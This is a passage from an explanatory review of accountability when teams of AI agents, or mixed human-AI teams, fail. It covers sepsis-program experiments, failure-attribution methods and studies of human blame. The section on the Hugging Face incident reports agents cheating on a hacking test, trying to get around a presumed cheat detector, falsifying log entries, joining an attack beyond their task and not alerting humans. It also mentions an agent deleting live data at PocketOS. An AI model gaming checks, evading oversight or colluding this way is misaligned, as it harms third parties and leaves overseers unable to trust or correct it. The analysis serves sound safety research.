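Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent "assumes alignment is someone else's responsibility". Their transcripts fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if each agent was simply doing its own narrow job. The gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, but this isn't reassuring, because GPT-4.1 already scored poorly on ethics when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send each other correctly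 formatted emails.

### Nobody tests the whole program

Srinivasan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested five Claude models and found no trend toward solving the problem as models improved, although the results for Opus 4.5 might suggest one. Their software teams had one manager and eight coders, and again built a program to choose patients for sepsis treatment.

The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100, or $1,445 per patient. The budget covers only 14 treatments, enough to catch at most half the cases. Agents therefore had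 to decide how many lives to risk to limit costs.

Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for the older Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from a team's results on a different task.

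Srinivasan and colleagues looked for two points at which a team could drop the problem. Coders who worked on separate parts might never run the whole program, and so never discover that it missed patients. If one did discover this, it might ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else because the fault lay outside its part. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record these behaviours, and concluded that they account for much of the gap. (Logicians use "diffusion" in a different sense, which comes later.)

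Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent working alone tests the whole program 90 percent of the time and fixes 90 percent of the faults it finds. It then prevents 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of such failures. Now suppose that eight coders work as a team, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of testing the whole program. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. If the team fixes half the faults it finds, it prevents only 17 percent of failures, even though each coder has done its assigned job.

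Developers often want an agent to keep to its assigned job. The agent at PocketOS caused harm by going beyond its task, and an agent told to fix whatever looks wrong might do the same. In the sepsis task, telling every coder it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy made one coder responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file, and had the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This supports the diffusion explanation but does not isolate the effect of responsibility, because the chosen coder also gained authority and the whole team gained information.

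### Spotting a bad teammate

Agents notice when a teammate misbehaves. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 rounds of a cooking game in which four GPT-5.4-mini agents had to prepare soup together. In three-quarters of the rounds, one agent had secret instructions to promise one thing and do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients in inconvenient places. It did so about 30 percent of the time.

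The other agents named the culprit in at least 88 percent of these rounds, but naming it was not enough to restore the team's output. They both named the culprit and described the problem in 61 percent of rounds with a promise-breaker, but in only 31 percent of rounds with misplaced ingredients. Heo and colleagues found a clear recovery only in the rounds with a promise-breaker. In those rounds, nearly half of the corrective messages said the sender would do the missing work itself. The culprit's secret instructions could not change, so blaming it could help only if the other agents reorganised.

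A stronger instruction to identify whoever was causing trouble helped with the hardest kind of culprit, but it also cut the output of teams without a culprit by 37.5 percent, because watching for misconduct took attention away from cooking. An employer who makes every agent police the others may slow the team down without getting a better account of what went wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

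In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

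OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each meant to work alone. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

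The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of their motives. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in how the test's scoring program worked, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group (an agent could have several motives). The agents expected the scoring program to check their transcripts for signs of cheating and were trying to get around that check, but OpenAI was not using one.

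Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that these agents tried to free-ride on their peers' work. The agents shared discoveries freely, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

But no agent alerted a human. Between three and six considered it but reasoned, for example, that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent decided to stay out of it, but another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

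The agents' failure to report the misconduct is weak evidence of diffusion of responsibility and somewhat better evidence of conformity. Darley and Latané's students could suppose that another witness had already gone for help, but most of these agents were taking part in the misconduct, and in their reasoning they mentioned peers who had joined in, not peers who might have reported it. The investigators also had no comparison group of agents that found the same opportunity alone.

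### Which agent was responsible?

Some agents mattered more than others, but none of their roles accounts for the whole incident.

| Role | What the agent did | Why it was not the whole cause |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of the main message board | Asked other agents for help with an impossible task | Agents had begun using another board about five hours earlier |
| Main organiser of the cheating | Sent hundreds of assignments | It did not lead the attack on Hugging Face |
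| Coordinators of the attack | Divided the work among the others | They relied on what other agents had found |
| Ordinary participant | Joined in, often without an assignment | Hundreds of others did the same |

Removing the founder would probably not have prevented the incident, because other agents had found a way to communicate without it. The organiser had wide influence, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But it lost interest in the attack when the attack did not serve its plans.

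It is also unclear what holding one of these agents responsible would mean. About 95 percent were copies of the same internal model. When the founder met a copy with the same task and a much larger budget, the founder passed on its notes and the copy became the organiser. Agents chose their own names, and one accidentally posted under another's name. Agents falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. An investigator can sometimes trace an action to a particular copy, but switching that copy off does not change the model or the circumstances.

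People at OpenAI decided how many agents to run at once, for how long and on which shared systems. They had paused some tests in early July after agents misused one of those systems, then replaced it and started again. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the replacement erased an earlier message board that OpenAI had not detected. Anderson adds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests. These choices are a better starting point for accountability than the rank of any agent. California has since sued the company over the incident.

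The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught several mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their remit did not cover how the agents' training led to this behaviour.

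### Safe members, unsafe group

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to groups. For example, in a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers used Claude to split the work into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other copies of Claude. A copy that would have refused the whole job could accept its own part because that part didn't reveal the purpose.

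One case is enough to show that safe members need not make a safe group, and the sepsis experiment is another. How often this happens is a separate question. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on two kinds of task, and Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap on the sepsis task. These results are consistent with the claim, but they rule out the stronger claim that a team is always less safe than its members.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker support than it first appears. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have made existing bad behaviour worse rather than caused it. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, different training might reduce the problem, though an agent that ignored all other agents would be of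 little use in a team.

How a developer decided that the members were safe also matters. GPT-5.4's tendency to repeat a false consensus is a trait of the individual model, and Shehata and Li found it by testing one copy at a time with imaginary peers. A developer could add such tests before releasing a model. But testing a single coder would not reveal that eight coders will leave the finished sepsis program untested. Only whoever assembles the team can discover that, by running the team on a realistic job and checking what it produces.

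## Can each member's part in an error be worked out?

Tests before release can reveal some of these problems, but after harm occurs, an investigator has to work backwards from the evidence. The NESS test that Porter and colleagues suggest gives only a yes or no answer, and at PocketOS the answer was yes for almost everyone involved. Computer scientists have proposed finer measures of each member's part and, more recently, have tried using AI models to find the decisive mistake in the records of failed runs.

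### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures how close an action came to deciding the outcome by itself. The action's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for this action alone to decide whether the outcome happened. An action that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

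Suppose two AI agents and an engineer vote on whether to release a new version of a program, and two votes are enough to approve it. They approve it, and it turns out to be faulty. If the vote was 2 to 1, with the engineer and one agent in favour, either of them could have stopped the release by voting against it. Nothing else had to change, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The agent that voted against has a degree of 0. If the vote was 3 to 0, the engineer could not have stopped the release by switching her vote alone. One of the agents would also have had to switch, so *k* is 1 and all three members have a degree of 1/2.

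The measure fits the intuition that a vote matters more when the result is close, but it has the awkward consequence that adding AI reviewers can lower a human reviewer's degree of responsibility. If the company adds eight more agents, requires six votes out of eleven, and all eleven approve, five others must switch before the engineer's vote is decisive. Her degree falls from 1/2 to 1/6, although she read the code just as carefully. Chockler and Halpern treat low degrees as a sign of fault tolerance, since no single component can then cause a failure. Low degrees are reassuring only if the reviewers would catch different faults, which copies of the same model may not do.

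Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a stricter test in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. Under this test, a member is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. A later section applies the test to decision structures.

### What each member knew

A member's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what the member knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. It is the member's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the member thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

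Suppose the engineer expects both agents to approve the release and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is faulty. Her degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the release is faulty and 0 if it isn't, so her degree of blame is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If an unread test report in her inbox would have raised her estimate to 80 percent, then her degree of blame, judged by what she should have known, is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Chockler and Halpern's definition works with either estimate, and they leave the choice to whoever is judging the case. They also point out that their measures ignore intentions and the alternatives a person had, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that the engineer is 40 percent guilty.

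The "should have known" version is easier to apply to an AI agent, because a good log shows what information the agent had received. Nobody can say with confidence what probability the agent assigned to a fault, or whether it assigned one at all.

### Shares that add up

The degrees of responsibility add up to 2 for the split vote and 1.5 for the unanimous one, so they don't directly give each member's share of a bill. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives shares that always add up to 1. If the members vote one at a time, each member's share is the fraction of all possible voting orders in which that member's vote settles the outcome. In the unanimous case, the second vote always settles it, and each member votes second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3.

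| Vote for the release | Votes needed | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 1 for each supporter, 0 for the objector | 1/2 for each supporter, 0 for the objector |
| 3 to 0 | 2 | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| 11 to 0 | 6 | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |

If the 3 to 0 vote led to a loss of $90,000, each member's share would be $30,000. Two of the three members are AI agents with no money, so someone would still have to decide which company pays their shares.

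The two measures differ most when many members fail to act. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident, and none alerted a human. If a single report would have stopped the attack, each agent could have stopped it alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 but a Shapley share of only 1/1,200. If working monitoring would also have stopped the attack, OpenAI's decision to switch it off has a degree of 1 and a share of 1/1,201, the same as any one agent, even though that decision mattered much more.

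Both measures also depend on how the investigator describes the case. Suppose two agents each send a command to delete the same database, and one command arrives a second before the other. If the description includes only who sent a command, each agent has a degree of 1/2, because either command was enough. If it also includes which command deleted the data, the slower agent was not a cause and has a degree of 0. The faster agent then has a degree of 1, or 1/2 if the investigator rules out the possibility that the slower command fails for no reason. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Without accurate times in the log, the investigator can't choose between the two descriptions.

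### Finding the mistake in a log

In a real run, agents may exchange a hundred messages before anyone notices a mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models can find the mistake. Its dataset, Who&When, contains logs of 184 failures by 127 teams of agents on questions that required tools such as a web browser. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

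Three experts marked the "decisive error" in each log, meaning the earliest step that would have turned failure into success if the agent had got it right. This took about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their annotations.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5 percent correct, compared with about 21 percent for random guessing. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, but with only 14.2 percent correct, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing.

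Several papers have since done better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had a model trace how errors spread or persisted in loops, shortlist up to four steps, and judge whether correcting each would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) shortened the log by following handoffs between agents and details, such as a number, that recur in several steps. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to pick out the step from a language model's internal activity. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also asked recent models the question directly.

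| Method | Model | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Zhang, Yin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 53% | 54% | 20% | 8% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67% | 74% | 50% | 33% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 66% | 52% | 33% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | – | – | 45% | 33% |
| Direct question, Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 82% | 51% | 36% |

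These results are only roughly comparable. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have in practice, while Liao and colleagues did not. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues appear to cover only about half of the logs. Still, a recent model with a simple prompt does about as well as the more elaborate methods. All of them fail to identify the exact step where the error occurred about half the time in short logs and two-thirds of the time in long ones.

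### Longer logs and uncertain answers

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step at fault in at most 23.6 percent of them. It named the responsible role in 52 percent, but always guessing the role most often at fault in each type of task would have been right in 40 percent.

People also disagree about these logs. When two annotators reviewed the same failure independently, they named the same role 66 percent of the time and the same step 40 percent of the time. In 38 percent of the pairs, they chose steps more than 20 apart. The annotators were master's and doctoral students in computer science, and two experts later settled the disagreements. A model's answer that differs from the final one may therefore be wrong, or it may match what some careful people chose.

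Jin and colleagues' tool scored 91 percent on a large set of artificially created failures, compared with 33 to 45 percent on Who&When. They had trained it on other failures from the same artificial set, which probably helped. A company buying such a tool should ask what kind of failures it was tested on.

AI investigators may also stop looking too soon. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested models on 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Nudging Claude Opus 4.8 to keep looking for unexamined evidence raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed causes and false ones, from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply letting it continue raised the score only to 0.479.

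Results are more reliable across many failures than for a single one. All three methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested correctly identified which member of Magentic-One made the most decisive errors overall. A company can use this result to decide which agent to fix first, but it will not help a customer who wants to know what went wrong with one loan.

### The choice of rule can change the culprit

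Suppose the lender's first agent writes "income consistent" about a forged payslip, and a second agent, meant to catch such mistakes, approves the summary. Correcting either step would have stopped the loan, so both agents have a degree of responsibility of 1. Under the rule used for Who&When, the first agent is the culprit because its error came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would name the second agent, because they look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and the team could still recover until the second agent missed the error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows for a set of steps instead of a single one, because failures often come from several compounding errors.

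No one can tell from the log which of these rules is right, because each is partly a decision about whom to hold to account. The choice matters when the checker is a person. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a tired employee who approved the agent's summary would take the blame for the agent's mistake, even if the employee had little chance of spotting it.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues blame whoever gave an instruction if it already contained the decisive error and the recipient only carried it out. They blame the recipient if it departed from the instruction or added an error of its own. In one of their cases, an agent that booked accommodation recorded nightly prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected the food budget but not the accommodation price, and the annotators blamed the accommodation agent. If a coordinator had told the agent to record prices that way, the coordinator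 would have been at fault under this rule.

*VerifyMAS* (2026) similarly excuses agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action also contributed to the error. This rule works well when the instruction contains a wrong price, but less well when the recipient should have refused the instruction, such as an order to delete live data.

None of these rules covers everyone in a mixed team. The tests consider only agents, roles or other parts of the software, so a method can trace an error to a coordinating agent but not to the manager who wrote the task. At PocketOS, such a method might have identified the step at which the agent used the token it had found, but it could not have identified the person who left the token there or the company whose interface immediately deleted the data.

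### What has to be on record?

Chen and colleagues also measured how much an investigation depends on the records. They collected 220 failures with full details of the task, the system's design and each agent's tools and instructions. For every step, they recorded which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and what its tools returned. With these full records, an AI investigator named the right component 66 percent of the time and the right step 30 percent of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When from its logs, which mostly contain only what agents produced.

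A mixed team also needs to record who instructed whom, because the methods that follow handoffs don't work without it. The lender needs to record the exact version of the model behind each summary, or it cannot tell which loans came after the supplier's change on 1 June. For each approval, it should keep the approver's name and what was on their screen, since the prompt may not have shown what the command would do. These logs will contain customers' payslips, so the lender also has to decide who may read them and for how long.

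An agent's name may identify it within one run, but not across several companies. If Railway's log had shown only which token was used, an investigator might have suspected PocketOS's web-domain software before the coding agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, linked to information an investigator could look up. A lasting identifier would let the investigator match a command in one company's log to an instruction in another's.

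The agents must not be able to choose their own names or falsify entries, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. The software that runs the agents should therefore assign the identifiers and keep the logs where the agents cannot write to them.

Even a perfect log has no entry for something nobody did. Carla never forwarded the supplier's release note, and an investigator could notice this only by comparing the log with a list of duties. Chen and colleagues can blame a checker for missing an error because checking was its job. But if the lender never decided whether forwarding the note was Carla's job, an investigator can't determine that from any log.

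### Can an agent's own explanation be trusted?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this is not always a reliable record of why they acted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to answer A to new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

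Models that investigate failures may also contain information that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the mistaken step from the internal activity of seven small models. On the short logs, Qwen 7B, one of these models, named the right step at most 14 percent of the time when asked, while its classifier found the step 48 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the mistake than their answers show. But the classifier learned from logs with the mistakes marked, so it may have picked up patterns that the model itself did not use.

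An investigator can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and running the agent again in a safe copy of the system. The PocketOS agent said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. If that guess was the cause, the agent should delete the volume less often in reruns where it is told that the volume holds live data.

Testing whether a step caused a failure takes more than one rerun, because agents behave differently from run to run. If an unchanged team succeeds in 8 of 20 reruns, a single success after correcting a step would prove little, but 18 successes in 20 would be good evidence that the step mattered. When Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator rerun failures, its accuracy at finding the right step rose slightly, from 30 to 33 percent.

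Experts chose the decisive errors in Who&When by judging what a correction would have done, without rerunning the tasks. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether correcting the steps their method identifies would make the task succeed. So far, the method's accuracy shows only how often it agrees with the experts, who may be wrong.

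## Whom do people blame when a mixed team fails?

Investigating the logs of a failed run may take weeks, but customers, colleagues and reporters often blame someone within a day, before anyone knows what went wrong. There are good reasons to expect them to blame the AI, since many people distrust algorithms, especially after seeing one make a mistake, and employees like to excuse themselves. But people also tend to think of a machine as carrying out instructions and of a person as someone who could have acted differently, so they may see the person working with the AI as the only one worth blaming.

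### Sharing a mistake with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested these predictions with 1,801 participants. Some participants read about a person and an AI system who processed loan applications together at a bank, and others read about two people doing the same work. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on sliders from 0 to 100. In some versions, they imagined being one of the members.

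| Experiment | Participants | Mistake | Whose share | Share beside an AI | Share beside a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Falsified client finances | Another employee's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | – | Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
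| 4, own view | 601 in both versions | Discrimination | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4, observer's view | – | Discrimination | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human received between 7 and 14 more points when working with an AI than with a human colleague. The paper also gives the 65.6 figure as 64.6, which would make the largest difference 13. The severity of the harm had no detectable effect. Participants who imagined themselves on the team took less than half of the responsibility when their partner was a person, which is consistent with people's tendency to excuse themselves. They took a larger share when their partner was an AI, even though they could easily have blamed it.

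People did not always blame themselves more than the AI. In the first experiment, people with an AI partner gave themselves an average of 47.8 of 100 points and the AI 52.2. Someone could cite that same result as evidence that people blame the AI. In the later experiments, people with an AI partner gave themselves more than half of the points on average.

Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the falsified finances case, the standard deviation was about 23 points when one team member was an AI and 11 when both were people. Most participants apparently stayed near the middle of the slider when both employees were human and there was no evidence against either. They took sides more often when the team included an AI, but did not all blame the same member.

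Nyilasy and colleagues explain the shift by perceived autonomy, or how free a team member seems to be to act on its own judgement. Participants in the second experiment thought the human had more autonomy relative to an AI than relative to a colleague, and this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average shift in a statistical analysis. In the fourth experiment, participants rated the teammate's ability to tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan. They credited the AI with less of a mind than a human colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. The third experiment showed no sign that people took more blame because an AI threatened their sense of worth.

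Autonomy therefore accounts for less than half of the shift, and even that may be an overestimate. Participants rated autonomy just after responsibility, using the same kind of slider between the two team members, so those who had moved one slider towards the human may have moved the next the same way out of habit. This habit would not have affected their ratings of the teammate's mind, which used a separate seven-point scale.

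It is also unclear whether the shift is a mistake. According to Nyilasy and colleagues, participants had no reason to depart from an even split. But participants may have assumed that a loan officer can overrule software more easily than they can overrule a colleague, and in many banks they would be right. Some of the shift could then reflect a sensible guess about who had control.

All the stories were hypothetical and concerned lending. The researchers did not preregister the studies, so they had not publicly committed to their analyses in advance. No participant risked losing a job by accepting blame, so a real loan officer facing dismissal might accept less. Participants also could not use the sliders to blame the managers who had put the AI on the team or the company that had supplied it.

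### When the AI chose the harmful step

In many real failures, people learn at least roughly who decided what. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments that gave participants this information in stories involving a user, an AI and money stolen from hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully or neither at all.

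| Who decided what | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI told the user to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, user chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

When only one party had chosen the crime, participants put most of the blame on that party, whether it was the human or the AI. But they judged a human more harshly for the same choice. A human who decided to hack the accounts received 94 points, compared with 74 for an AI. A human who ordered the hacking received 87, compared with 57 for an AI. So both of the original predictions can be right, because people blame an AI when it has clearly acted on its own but hold a human to a stricter standard.

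Blame on the user also depended on who else was in the story. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants then blamed the user less, although the new story also said the user had left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame on the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing.

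These comparisons use people from different experiments, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the groups. If the drop is real, the way a company describes its product will influence whom people blame. An operator who works with "an AI" may get more of the blame than one who works with a planner, a coder and a reviewer, even if the software is identical.

Findings on automated driving are also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had made an error. It also cites an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more across all the situations tested.

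### When people feel less responsible themselves

Other researchers have found that working with an AI makes people feel less responsible. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at the consulting firm BCG ran an experiment on how managers treat AI agents that their company lists as staff. They introduced an assistant as an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee, and measured how well human-resources and finance professionals found errors in documents (*AI Framing and Review Behavior*, AEA RCT Registry, 2026).

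BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports results from more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18 percent fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 percentage points more to the AI.

This result and the lending experiments can both be right, because the two teams of researchers varied different things. Wiles and colleagues changed the AI's job title, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human partner and always described the AI as a member of the team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager accepts 70 percent of the responsibility for an error when working with an AI tool, 61 percent with an AI employee and 50 percent with a human employee. Calling the AI an employee then lowers the manager's share by 9 points, but the manager still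 accepts 11 points more than with a human employee.

The managers in Wiles's experiment also had documents to check, whereas the participants in the lending experiments only imagined a mistake. The drop in errors found is more worrying than the change in opinions about accountability, because more errors would reach customers. The managers may have checked less because they felt less accountable, or the word "employee" may have affected both separately, for instance by making the AI seem more competent.

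The AI's role in a decision could matter too. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input diffuses users' perceived responsibility for racial bias, the opposite of what happened in the lending stories about discrimination. A person who has followed a recommendation can point to it afterwards, but the lending stories described only a team and a bad result, without any recommendation.

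### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

An AI cannot pay compensation, so someone else has to bear any blame people assign to it. Nguyen and colleagues studied who bears that blame, in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself.

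Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One juror gave it 65 percent of the fault for the lost data because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". This juror did not blame the company separately, because it had played no direct part in the deletion. Participants who thought everyday AI systems had plans or feelings were hardly more likely to blame the AI, which fits Nyilasy and colleagues' finding about perceived minds.

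Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors who had first divided the fault identically in a story about a leaked manuscript reassigned the AI's 15 percent in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second division, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
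| Second division, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second division, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

With the AI removed, Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B raised everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

Whether juror B treated the victim and user unfairly depends on whether a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. If it should, any part of the AI's share that went to anyone else was misplaced, and 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 percent) moved some of its fault to the victim or user. If a proportional increase in the victim's and user's shares is fair, 26 of 95 judgements (27 percent) still gave one of them more than that.

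The result is also relevant to the lending experiments, in which participants could blame only the two team members. Those who thought it pointless to blame an AI, or who would rather have blamed the bank, could only move the slider towards the human.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside.

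One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Humans had also designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. But Elish observes that "human error" in such reports usually means the operator's error.

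Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to be causing the problem. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

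American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if few pilots could handle the emergency that follows. By that definition, the autopilot had not failed, which left only the pilots to blame.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. But television stations repeatedly played a video of the driver looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

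The operators in all three cases made mistakes, or at least failed to prevent the accident. Elish claims that they received more blame than their control justified, which she has to argue from the details of each case. Because she chose the cases, they cannot show how often moral crumple zones form.

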